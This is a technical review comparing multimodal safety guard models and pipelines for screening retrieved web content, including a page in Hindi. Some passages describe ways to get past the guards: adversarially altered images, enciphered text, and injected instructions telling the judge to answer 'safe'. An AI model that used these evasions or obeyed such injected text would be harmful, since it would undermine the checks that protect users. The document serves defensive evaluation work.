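Both guards' training transferred to video, but not well enough to rely on. They still missed about half of the harmful videos, although they caught more than 90% of harmful requests in text. Training on video did not guarantee reliable detection either. OmniGuard-7B, which had trained on some 60,000 clips from other collections, caught only 26% of the same harmful videos.

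### Shared blind spots

A guard model that applies what it has learned to every format may also miss the same harm in every format. With separate filters, the image classifier may catch what the text filter missed.

Wang and colleagues' results on enciphered text, such as harmful requests in Morse code, give this objection some support. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B caught none of these requests, and neither did either size of OmniGuard or GuardReasoner-Omni, which all come from the same model family. When the enciphered text was inside an image, OmniGuard-7B caught only 9%. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 67%, so failure in one format doesn't always extend to another. But it also flagged 74% of the harmless images with jailbreak-like instructions, and it may have been reacting to the wording of the request without deciphering anything.

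Developers can correct such a blind spot through training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their own version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which caught 75% of the enciphered text and all of the enciphered images. But it also raised false alarms on 88% of the harmless images with suspicious instructions, about twice the base model's rate.

Pipelines of separate filters are often no more independent than a single guard model. If everything goes through one English text filter, a coded term that the filter misses will pass in every format. Separate classifiers that work directly on each format offer more protection, as long as they don't share a base model or training data. An operator with a unified guard can get some of the same protection by adding a second guard from a different model family.

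A unified guard's vulnerability to deliberate attack is harder to dismiss. Because the guard judges text and pictures together, a doctored picture can change its verdict on the text. Using full access to Llama Guard 3 Vision, whose weights are public, Chi and colleagues slightly altered the images in 100 harmful conversations to make the answer "safe" as likely as possible. The share of harmful prompts that the guard passed rose from 21% to 70%. Someone who wanted the Hindi page to get through could try the same with a decorative photograph. In a pipeline of separate filters, any of which can block a page, the photograph would not affect the text filter. Chi and colleagues suggest adding a text-only check beside the guard where safety is critical, which brings back one of the separate filters that a unified guard is meant to replace.

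## The case for using the main model itself as the judge

Guard models are usually much smaller than the models they protect, so the main model can often interpret content that its guard can't. For example, a Hindi page might include a paragraph typed in Latin letters, full of slang and English words. A small guard may pass the paragraph because it can interpret very little of it, while the main model can interpret all of it. Using the main model as the judge removes this gap, because the same model filters the content and processes it.

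The gap exists partly because a model's general training covers far more languages and notations than its safety training does, as Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) explain in *MULTIGUARD*. The model can therefore follow a harmful request in a language in which it was never trained to refuse. A guard trained mostly on English examples has a similar weakness.

Blind spots also do less damage when the main model is the judge. If a page is in a cipher the model can't read, the judge will pass it, but the main model can't use it either. Agents with tools are an exception because they might run a program that decodes the page, so the operator has to screen the decoded text too.

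*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) makes the argument theoretically. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it can be computationally infeasible for filters outside a model to catch harmful prompts and answers. This is a worst-case result about what a filter can guarantee, and it doesn't measure how many ordinary web pages a small guard would miss.

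### Asking for a verdict

The simplest method is to run a second instance of the main model without tools or access to the user's conversation. Its instructions contain the policy, and its input is the Hindi page. It returns a verdict, perhaps with the number of the broken rule and a short reason. The software gives the page to the first instance only if the verdict is favourable.

The operator needs no training data and can change the policy by editing the instructions. But a large model has to process every accepted page twice.

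### Reading the model's internal state

An activation probe avoids the second reading. As a language model processes a page, each of its layers produces a vector for every token. A linear probe turns one of these vectors into a score:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the chosen layer's vector, which has 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The probe's weights, w, are a list of the same length, and w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this sum up or down, and the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the content is harmful.

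With only three numbers, h might be (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), with weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.7. Then:

w·h = 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5

p = σ(1.5 − 0.7) = σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69

To find w and b, a developer runs labelled examples through the model, records h for each, and adjusts the probe until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The model doesn't change. A long page produces many scores, and developers combine them in different ways. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* smooths scores over consecutive tokens so that an isolated high score doesn't block a text, whereas Kramár and colleagues use the highest score.

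Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, tested a more elaborate version. For several layers, they stored the average vector of safe prompts and of harmful ones, then measured which average a new prompt was closer to. They passed a weighted sum of the layers' results through a sigmoid. The method added less than 0.001% to the computation needed to read the prompt. Across eight sets of text prompts, its average F1 was between 86.0 and 90.2, depending on which 7- or 8-billion-parameter model it ran on. Five separate guard models scored between 73.1 and 88.9, so the operator lost little or no accuracy by not using one.

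A probe can't keep a retrieved page away from the main model, because the vector h exists only once the model has processed the page. The software can still discard the page, along with everything the model computed from it, before the model writes anything. To use a probe, the operator also needs access to the model's internal state, which customers of a closed model usually don't have.

Probes may also be better at detecting a dangerous subject than at telling harmful uses of it from legitimate ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares harmful requests with legitimate requests about the same material, such as those a security researcher might make. A harmful request could score higher than its legitimate counterpart, but scores overlapped across pairs, so a threshold that caught the harmful requests would also block legitimate ones. Similarly, a threshold that catches scripts for running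 a scam could also block news reports about one.

### Finding layers where languages and formats align

Verma and colleagues built a classifier that uses a model's internal vectors and works across languages and formats. They call it OmniGuard in their paper, but the conference lists it as MultiGuard, which distinguishes it from the OmniGuard built by Zhu, Wen and colleagues.

They first looked for layers where a sentence and its translation have similar vectors. For each layer, they calculated a "universality score":

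U = average similarity of true translation pairs − average similarity of mismatched pairs

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Subtracting the second average matters because some layers give all sentences similar vectors, whatever they mean. In Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter text model, the score for natural languages peaked at layer 57 of 81. The team did the same with pictures and captions in a second model and with recordings and transcripts in a third. It then trained a separate small neural network for each model, using the vectors from the chosen layer. Because each classifier was trained on a different model, the experiment doesn't show that one classifier can cover every format.

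The text classifier was trained on 2,800 English examples and their translations into about half of 73 languages, 20 of which were ciphers. The paper reports gains over the strongest baseline of 11.57 percentage points for multilingual prompts and 20.44 for image prompts. The first figure overstates the system's lead. It matches the gap between MultiGuard (85.5%) and the guard PolyGuard (74.0%), averaged over 13 test sets, but another guard, AegisGuard, averaged 80.4% on the same sets, about five points behind MultiGuard.

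For images, MultiGuard averaged 88.3%, compared with 67.9% for VLMGuard, which was trained on the same data. Most of the difference came from pictures of disguised text, such as mirrored or rotated writing. On ordinary picture-and-question pairs, MultiGuard led by less than seven points. The image results concern the detection of harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. This is a serious omission because the classifier's training data had 3,024 harmful pairs and only 517 harmless ones.

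MultiGuard averaged 93.1% on nine sets of spoken requests, and Verma and colleagues knew of no other audio guard to compare it with. In six of the nine sets, the speech came from the same synthesiser as the training recordings. The talk on the Hindi page would probably be harder. On a set of harmful text requests, the classifier took 0.04 seconds, while the fastest separate guard took 4.85, about 120 times as long. The 0.04 seconds don't include the time the main model takes to read the text, but it has to read the text anyway if it is going to use it.

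MultiGuard's results bear directly on the argument from equal understanding. Across languages, its accuracy generally rose with the underlying model's ability to tell positive from negative sentences, so it worked best where the model understood most. When harmful text was encoded in base64, which represents data as letters and digits, and placed inside a picture, the model could read little of it and MultiGuard caught 0.4%.

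### General models compared with people and with guards

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested prompted judging on brand safety, the commercial task of keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers dislike. The test used 1,500 social media videos in about a dozen languages, 500 for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Professional reviewers labelled the first 60 seconds of each video. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and one "yes" put the video in the category.

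| Judge | F1, text only | F1, text and visuals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 87 | $419 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86 | 88 | $25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84 | 90 | $28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86 | 91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 86 | 91 | $28 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 84 | 86 | $459 |
| Human reviewers | – | 98 | $974 |

The human score is probably too high, since the reviewers supplied the labels and a senior colleague checked only a sample of them. The "text only" column includes speech transcripts, so it resembles a pipeline that converts everything to text. Seeing the video helped most with death, injury and military conflict, where Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 79 to 91. It made almost no difference for children's content, which titles and transcripts usually reveal.

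These models and their prices are now out of date. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. Of these, 1,000 were a random sample of all posts on the network, and the team judged 2.7% of that sample unsafe. The table gives results for the random sample.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
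|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 41 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30% | 83% | 44 |
| Llama Guard 4, given Bluesky's policy | 16% | 50% | 24 |
| Llama Guard 4, using its own categories | 9% | 42% | 14 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 22 |

Meta made Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, so comparing the two gives the best support here for using a general model. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Scout even with the same policy. Shieldstral, a newer guard trained to accept different policies, also scored below the general model it came from (13 against 35), because it flagged a third of the random posts. But the sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so each one changes recall by nearly four points, and even the best judge was wrong in almost half of its flags.

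Trained guards compare better with general models on standard safety benchmarks. OmniGuard matched general models many times its size, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues report that GuardReasoner-Omni compares well with general models on audio. Llama Guard and its relatives were trained on chatbot conversations, which are quite different from Bluesky posts. Retrieved web pages differ from both, so an operator should test any guard on such pages before trusting its benchmark scores.

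### A general model trained to apply policies

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a compromise between a general model and a guard. OpenAI fine-tuned it from its general gpt-oss models, and it reasons from a written policy supplied with the content. A traditional classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), reasoning from the policy comes from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.

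OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), a technical report on the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, includes a demanding test in which the model receives several policies at once and has to label the text correctly under all of them.

| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
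| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the larger gpt-oss model's score by almost 14 points and put it ahead of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest general models. This contradicts the simplest case for using the main model, because training in judgment made up for the smaller model's lower general ability. On ToxicChat, a public set of user queries, GPT-5 Thinking was slightly ahead, with an F1 of 81.0 against 79.3 and 79.9 for the two safeguard models.

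OpenAI still suggests considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks if there is enough training data. For biology and self-harm, it runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only relevant material to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power in some of its launches.

The written reasoning helps a reviewer see why the model blocked the Hindi page, but it may describe a policy that nobody gave the model. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content. The models also accept only text, so the scan and the talk would still need converting to text.

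### Reading is not judging

All six models in Levi and colleagues' study misclassified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. They presumably understood that the subject was caffeine but still misapplied the category, which suggests that understanding content isn't enough to classify it correctly.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) measured this problem with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29, and the third expresses similar rules in an invented vocabulary. A model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks. GPT-5.5 did this in 54.0% of cases under the first policy, 35.3% under the second and 12.9% under the third.

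These scores understate the judge's accuracy on individual rules, because a case counts as correct only if the judge gets every rule right. If errors were independent, a judge that was right about each rule 96% of the time would get all 16 right in about 52% of cases (0.96^16), and all 29 right in about 31%. The longer list alone could explain the drop from the first policy to the second, but not the drop to the third. A filter's task is also easier, because it only has to detect that a page breaks at least one rule.

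The type of error is more worrying for retrieval. GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook statements that the chatbot had quoted or denied for ones the chatbot endorsed. Web pages often contain quotations, and a judge that makes this mistake would block a newspaper article that quotes a threat in order to condemn it.

Smaller guards have the same problem. Given the whole policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b found the exact set of broken rules in 38.6% of cases at the first level and only 2.0% at the second. Asking about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged, raised its second-level score to 42.3% and GPT-5.5's from 35.3% to 51.5%. More detailed policies also help. In the Bluesky experiment, adding specific rules and exceptions to the category labels roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. An operator can therefore reduce misjudgment without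 changing the model, though checking 29 rules one by one takes 29 requests per page.

### When judge and reader make the same mistake

If the judge is a copy of the main model, the two are likely to make the same mistakes. This is fairly harmless when neither can interpret a passage, as with the unreadable cipher. But if the model can interpret a harmful passage and misclassifies it as acceptable, the judge will pass it and the main model will use it.

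Adding judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth from the average correlation between their errors, φ:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test.

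Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable. None of these results comes from screening web pages, where models could share more or fewer errors.

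A small guard shares the main model's lack of independence as a judge, since developers usually build it from a general language model. Checks that work differently, such as matching files against known abuse images or having people review a random sample of accepted pages, offer more protection than another language model.

### Refusals and hidden instructions

A model trained to avoid harmful subjects may refuse to classify them. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 0.4%. The published scores exclude these cases. Some services also block hazardous requests before the model answers, so Levi and colleagues switched this blocking off where they could.

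The operator can treat a refusal as a flag and send the page to another model. This is safe but can be wasteful. If the judge refused 5% of harmless pages and a question retrieved 40 of them, two would go to the second model unnecessarily. Asking GPT-5.5 about one rule at a time reduced its refusals to 2.1%. A probe avoids the problem because it produces a number even when the model would have refused to answer.

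The judge also has to read the page, which may contain instructions addressed to it, such as an order to answer "safe". Specialised training doesn't necessarily help it resist them. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make a model say "access granted" against its system instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the general model it came from. The smaller one resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its original. These tests were done in chat, where OpenAI doesn't recommend using the safeguard models, but they suggest that training the models to apply policies made them easier to hijack.

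Operators can limit the danger through the layout of the prompt. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts the policy in the system instruction and the material under review in a marked, untrusted region, where the guard treats any instructions as evidence. If the judge also has no tools, a successful attack can change only its verdict. But a wrong verdict sends the page on to the main model, which has the same weaknesses and does have tools. An operator who uses the main model as the judge therefore still needs a separate detector for prompt injection, preferably one that runs before the judge reads the page.

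## Accuracy on one format at a time

A unified guard has to divide its training among several formats, so it might do worse at each than a guard trained on that format alone. Zhu, Liu and colleagues ran the fullest test of this so far, comparing their unified guard, GuardReasoner-Omni, with specialists for text and video as well as with general models. The current version of their paper covers models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B), trained on 181,000 samples of text, images, video and audio. The original version covered 2B and 4B models that had no audio training, so figures from the two versions don't match.

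### Two stages of training

GuardReasoner-Omni starts from Qwen2.5-Omni, the general model behind OmniGuard. In the first stage of training, it learned, as OmniGuard did, to imitate reasoning that a much larger teacher model had written to fit the correct labels. A judge model checked that this reasoning supported the labels and covered every harmful element, and the teacher corrected any faults. The team discarded samples that still failed after three attempts. GuardReasoner-Omni writes its reasoning first, so the reasoning can influence its two verdicts, one on the user's prompt and one on the AI model's response.

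The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a formula rewards the better ones. The first-stage model answered each training sample eight times, and the team kept only the hard samples, those the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same sample. If all eight answers are equally wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing, and if all eight are right, they differ only in length.

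For a correctly formatted answer, the reward is:

reward = accuracy − length penalty

Each correct verdict adds 0.5 to the accuracy term. The penalty applies only if both verdicts are right and the answer is longer than 250 tokens:

length penalty = 0.4 × tanh((L − 250) / 250)

Here L is the number of tokens, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A fully correct answer of 500 tokens loses 0.4 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.30 and earns 0.70. An answer with one wrong verdict earns 0.50, whether it has 500 tokens or 100. It can't outscore a fully correct answer by being shorter, because a fully correct answer earns more than 0.60 at any length. The model also loses no reward for reasoning at length about a case it hasn't solved.

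Most of the accuracy came from the first stage. The second stage raised the 3B model's average F1 from 85.3 to 86.2 on prompts and from 71.5 to 72.8 on responses. The length penalty shortened the model's average answer from 281 tokens to 177 without lowering either score, which matters mainly for cost.

### Text

The strongest text specialist in the comparison was Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen Team describes in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). It supports 119 languages and dialects and was trained on more than 1.19 million samples, over six times as many as GuardReasoner-Omni had for all four formats. It sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", a label for content that some applications would allow and others wouldn't. Controversial text counts as unsafe in the strict setting and safe in the loose one.

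| F1 in Zhu and colleagues' tests | Text prompts | Text responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 84.33 | 76.07 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 76.36 | 78.47 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 84.20 | 76.33 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 76.76 | 78.78 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 83.75 | 75.29 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 81.99 | 74.98 |

The best specialist, Qwen3Guard, leads the 3B unified guard by about half a point on prompts and 3.5 points on responses. A retrieved page is probably more like a response than a prompt, so the larger gap may be the relevant one. But Qwen3Guard needs a different setting for each of these results. With the loose setting for both, its lead on responses would be less than a point.

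Qwen3Guard 4B's half-point lead on prompts also depends on how the average is calculated. Zhu and colleagues weight each test set by its size, and ToxicChat, where Qwen3Guard does better, makes up 41% of the text prompts. The 3B unified guard scores higher on six of the nine sets and would lead by 89.7 to 89.3 if every set counted equally.

Differences this small matter little because the definition of harm can change a score far more. *FlexGuard* (2026) compares guards under strict and loose definitions. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose definition, and GPT-5's score varied by more than 8%. An operator would gain more from matching the guard's strictness to the policy than from choosing between these two guards.

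Evidence on whether adding formats makes a guard worse at text is mixed. Zhu and colleagues compare a guard that accepts four formats with two related guards, the text-only GuardReasoner and GuardReasoner-VL, which also accepts images. On text prompts, the 3B versions score 80.4 for the text-only guard, 78.5 with images and 83.8 with all four formats. On responses, the scores fall slightly, from 76.9 to 75.8 to 75.3. The three guards have different base models and training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding formats. Meta's guards show a clearer decline. In the Qwen Team's tests, the text-only Llama Guard 3 scored 79.4 on English prompts and 70.7 on responses, while the larger Llama Guard 4 scored 75.9 and 67.5.

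Developers ran most of these tests on their own guards, and three of the nine sets of text prompts come from collections that also supplied GuardReasoner-Omni's training data. Zhu, Wen and colleagues likewise report that OmniGuard beat specialised guards in their own tests. Independent results for GuardReasoner-Omni are less consistent. When Wang and colleagues ran the released models, the 3B version scored 66 on ToxicChat, compared with the developers' 80, and 83 on OpenAI's moderation set, compared with the developers' 76. As in their test of OmniGuard, Wang and colleagues used different instructions from those the guard had trained on, and the labels may have differed too.

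In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) report that GuardReasoner-Omni 3B scored more than five points higher than every specialised text guard in their comparison. This is weaker support than it appears. Their figures for GuardReasoner-Omni match those in the original GuardReasoner-Omni paper to two decimal places, so they probably didn't rerun the tests. Their scores for Qwen3Guard mostly resemble those of its strict setting, which does badly on prompts. They also report an F1 of 57.6 for the text guard YuFeng-XGuard on a test set where Zhu and colleagues measured 88.5, a gap large enough to suggest that the set-ups differed.

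### Images

GuardReasoner-Omni 7B averages 92.4 on Zhu and colleagues' image tests, compared with 76.1 for GuardReasoner-VL 7B. Most of this lead comes from images paired with text. Nearly half the samples come from SPA-VL, a dataset that also supplied training data, and GuardReasoner-Omni scores above 99 on it.

On the three sets of images without text, weighted by size, the lead shrinks to 2.6 points for the 7B models (78.2 against 75.6) and 2.4 points for the 3B models (76.9 against 74.5). On the same sets, Jiang and colleagues tested two other guards that read text and images. SingGuard-4B averaged 73.4 and Shieldstral 74.5, both slightly below GuardReasoner-Omni 3B. But SingGuard-4B beat GuardReasoner-Omni 3B on two of the three sets, even though GuardReasoner-Omni's training had drawn on all three.

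### Video

*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard built only for video. A small network divides a video into events, and the guard examines one frame from each. It processes each policy rule separately, so the order of the rules doesn't affect the verdict, and keeps only the parts of the frames most relevant to each rule. Discarding up to 90% of the video tokens this way lowered performance by less than 1%. The guard covers sexual content, abuse, violence, misinformation, illegal activities and extremism.

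Zhu and colleagues had only accuracy figures for SafeWatch, so they calculated their own models' accuracy for comparison.

| Accuracy | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | FVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch 8B | 96.40% | 93.80% | 79.80% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 89.66% | 94.00% | 62.37% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 89.66% | 94.88% | 57.35% |

SafeWatch scores much higher than the other guard on UCF-Crime (surveillance footage) and FVC (verified and debunked user videos). The two guards score about the same on XD-Violence. However, Chen and colleagues tested SafeWatch on random samples of these collections, so the guards may not have judged the same clips. Chen and colleagues also describe accuracy as measuring whether a guard finds the correct policy violation, which is harder than deciding whether a clip is harmful.

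Jiang and colleagues ran SafeWatch themselves and got much worse results. The next table gives F1 scores, which aren't directly comparable with the accuracy figures above.

| F1 | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | FVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 89.58 | 95.07 | 70.91 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 89.86 | 95.86 | 69.09 |
| HolmesVAU 2B | 82.47 | 95.92 | 63.51 |
| SafeWatch 8B, run by Jiang and colleagues | 60.47 | 63.00 | 61.64 |
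| Llama Guard 4 | 8.16 | 19.03 | 28.43 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B, without guard training | 0.00 | 0.34 | 4.55 |

The change from accuracy to F1 can't explain SafeWatch's drop on UCF-Crime. GuardReasoner-Omni's accuracy and F1 on this set imply that roughly half the clips are harmful, and with that mix, a guard with 96% accuracy would also have an F1 of about 96. Either Jiang and colleagues used different instructions, clips or model weights, or Chen and colleagues' result doesn't carry over to this test. SafeWatch's lead is uncertain until someone runs both guards on the same videos.

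HolmesVAU, a more limited specialist, detects anomalies such as fights, explosions and accidents, and concentrates on the frames where something unusual seems to happen. *Holmes-VAU* (2024) describes its training set of more than 70,000 annotations of clips, events and whole videos. GuardReasoner-Omni matches it on XD-Violence and beats it on the other two test sets. But GuardReasoner-Omni was trained on data from UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, and it scores much lower on FVC, which isn't among its listed training sources.

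The last two rows show that a model can accept a format and still miss most of the harmful content in it. Llama Guard 4 has no video input, so Zhu and colleagues gave it 16 frames from each clip and counted the clip as flagged if it flagged any frame. Its F1 of 8 on UCF-Crime means it probably caught only about 4% of the harmful clips. An operator could build the same workaround in an afternoon and wrongly believe that the system now screened video.

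Qwen3-Omni's near-zero video scores look strange, because it accepts video and averages 83.59 on Zhu and colleagues' audio prompts. A likely cause is the instructions, which ask whether a user's request is harmful, while surveillance footage of a robbery contains no request. GuardReasoner-Omni had trained on the same wording and learned to apply it to such clips. When Wang and colleagues instead asked Qwen3-Omni to assess the safety of the content, it scored 85 on the videos from SafeWatch's benchmark.

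Wang and colleagues' tests also suggest that GuardReasoner-Omni's high video scores don't transfer well to unfamiliar videos. The 3B and 7B models scored 95 and 97 on SafeWatch's benchmark, another of their training sources. They caught only 18% and 8% of the harmful requests conveyed by unfamiliar videos without accompanying text. In the same collection, they caught 87% of text requests and at least 97% of image or audio requests, so the problem was specific to video.

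Small frames may be part of the reason. GuardReasoner-Omni's training used one frame per second of video, up to 128 frames, each with at most about 50,000 pixels (224 by 224). That is enough detail to recognise a fight, but often too little to read a slide. Videos of fights and crimes are also a poor test of whether a guard can catch videos that teach people how to do harm, which may show no violence.

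### False alarms outside text

Wang and colleagues also measured false alarms by giving the guards harmless questions, some with a picture, recording or video attached.

| Share of harmless items wrongly flagged | Text | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, before guard training | 9% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 3% | 20% | 23% | 59% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 1% | 21% | 37% | 47% |

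For the 7B model, guard training reduced false alarms on text but greatly increased them on everything else. The unfamiliar instructions may have contributed, but Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem. After they removed the harmful parts from 550 multimedia requests, GuardReasoner-Omni 3B still flagged 24% of them, while Qwen3-Omni flagged 10%. Most pages in retrieval are harmless, so GuardReasoner-Omni's false alarms matter more there than its half-point deficit on text prompts.

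### Audio

Zhu and colleagues compared GuardReasoner-Omni's audio results only with Qwen3-Omni's. The 3B and 7B models averaged 85.9 and 86.0 on prompts, about two points higher than Qwen3-Omni. The comparison included no specialised audio guard and no pipeline that transcribed the speech and sent it to a text guard. The results therefore can't show whether an operator loses accuracy by giving up a specialised filter.

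The average also obscures a serious weakness on MuTox, the collection of toxic speech clips on which OmniGuard did badly too. GuardReasoner-Omni scores only 42 (3B) and 45 (7B) on MuTox, but between 98 and 100 on three of the five sets. MuTox was among the training sources, so unfamiliar material can't explain the low scores.

### The Hindi page, item by item

An operator could reasonably choose either kind of guard for the typed text and should focus on setting its strictness. The scores above are mostly for English, so the operator would need to test both guards on Hindi pages before choosing.

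The choice is harder for the scan. Wang and colleagues found that GuardReasoner-Omni caught about 95% of a set of harmful instructions presented as images of text. But those images contain short English phrases, not a full page of small Hindi print. Zhu and colleagues limited training images to about 1.6 million pixels. At that size, the lowercase letters on a page of 10-point print are about nine pixels high. That is better than the five pixels in NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, but text recognition can work from the scan at full resolution. Until someone tests both methods on scanned pages, text recognition followed by a good text guard seems the safer choice, with an image guard for any photographs.

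The MuTox scores are a reason not to rely on a unified guard alone for the recorded talk. An operator could transcribe the talk and send the transcript to a text guard, then run the unified guard on the recording to catch what depends on tone. If either guard could block the talk, a false alarm from the unified guard would be enough to block it, so the operator should probably give the talk a second check when that guard flags it.

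Neither kind of guard has been shown to catch harmful instructions on slides in a video. If the talk came with video, the operator could extract still frames at full resolution and treat each new slide as another scan.

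## Content that spans formats or falls between filters

An operator might find good separate filters for the Hindi page's text, scan and talk, and still let through content that none of them can classify. These gaps come in four kinds. As a harmless example, suppose the operator's policy bans film spoilers.

| Gap | Example | What a unified guard changes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint risk | The words "This is the killer" beside an actor's photo | It can catch this if it receives both parts together and has learned to combine them |
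| Meaning lost in conversion | A diagram with an arrow from killer to victim, which text recognition turns into a list of names | It needs no conversion for formats it reads directly |
| Wrong filter | A Hindi spoiler in Latin letters, which the system sends to its English filter | It needs no sorting by format or language |
| No filter | A spoken review, in a system without an audio filter | It helps only if it accepts audio |

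A unified guard can also lose meaning if it shrinks a page until small print is illegible or skips the frame that shows the ending. If the system submits a page's text and pictures separately, the guard cannot assess them in combination. With a guard limited to one image per request, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, two photos that together give away an ending would arrive in different requests.

No guard accepts every format a page may link to, such as spreadsheets, compressed archives and 3D models. Under any design, the operator can close this gap by blocking or escalating any content that no filter has assessed, but this also holds back harmless files.

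### Why separate verdicts can't catch a joint risk

One example, from the OmniGuard paper, is a post that puts the words "I want to fly" beside a photo of a person on a rooftop. Suppose a text filter and an image filter each label their part acceptable or violating, and a rule combines the two labels. Each part is harmless alone, so the rule must decide on the post from two "acceptable" labels.

The same words beside a photo of an airliner also produce R(0, 0), as does almost every ordinary illustrated page, so the rule has to treat them all the same way as the rooftop post. If R(0, 0) means "block", the system blocks nearly everything, and if it means "pass", the rooftop post gets through. Changing the votes or weights, or adding another filter that judges only one part, doesn't solve this.

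Adding up scores doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that the gardener is the killer in film A and the doctor is the killer in film B. The caption "The killer in film A" is a spoiler beside the gardener's photo but not beside the doctor's, and the reverse is true for film B. Let a and b be the scores of the two captions, g and d the scores of the two photos, and τ the threshold above which the system blocks a page. To get all four pages right, the system needs:

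a + g > τ and b + d > τ

a + d ≤ τ and b + g ≤ τ

Adding the first pair gives a + b + g + d > 2τ, and adding the second pair gives a + b + g + d ≤ 2τ. Both can't be true, so no choice of scores and threshold works. A more complicated rule could work only if the scores identified the film and the person, and then they would describe the content as well as measure harm.

### Passing descriptions instead of verdicts

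A pipeline can get around this by passing on descriptions. An image captioner might write "a person standing at the edge of a roof", and a text model that receives this with "I want to fly" has enough information to recognise the risk. But the captioner could also describe the same photo accurately as "a city skyline at sunset". The joint-risk item would then pass because the caption left out the person.

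*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a child-safety filter that works roughly this way. It sends a 7-billion-parameter text model the words found in an image and the names of detected objects, but not the image itself. For the rooftop photo, the only object names might be "person" and "building", which don't reveal where the person is standing.

Another option is to pass features, the vectors that an encoder computes from each part, to a small classifier that evaluates them together. Vectors can preserve details that a caption leaves out. But the classifier needs labelled text-image pairs for training, and an operator who replaces one encoder will probably have to retrain the classifier too. The result is close to a small unified guard and loses some of the pipeline's ease of repair.

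AudioGuard, a pipeline for recordings, passes on labelled cues and combines them by written rules. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, trained one model to score voices and sounds and another to score transcripts for harmful content. A rule might be:

block if (public figure's voice ≥ 0.5) and (misinformation ≥ 0.5)

The system reports a public figure's voice so that the rule can use it, even though the voice alone isn't a violation. An operator can read and change such rules without retraining either model. Accuracy depends heavily on the two thresholds. On the team's own benchmark, it averaged 87% with both at 0.5, 36% with both at 0.1 and 40% with both at 0.9. Someone also has to foresee each dangerous combination. To catch the rooftop post, the system would need a cue for a person at a height, a cue for talk of flying, and a rule that connects them.

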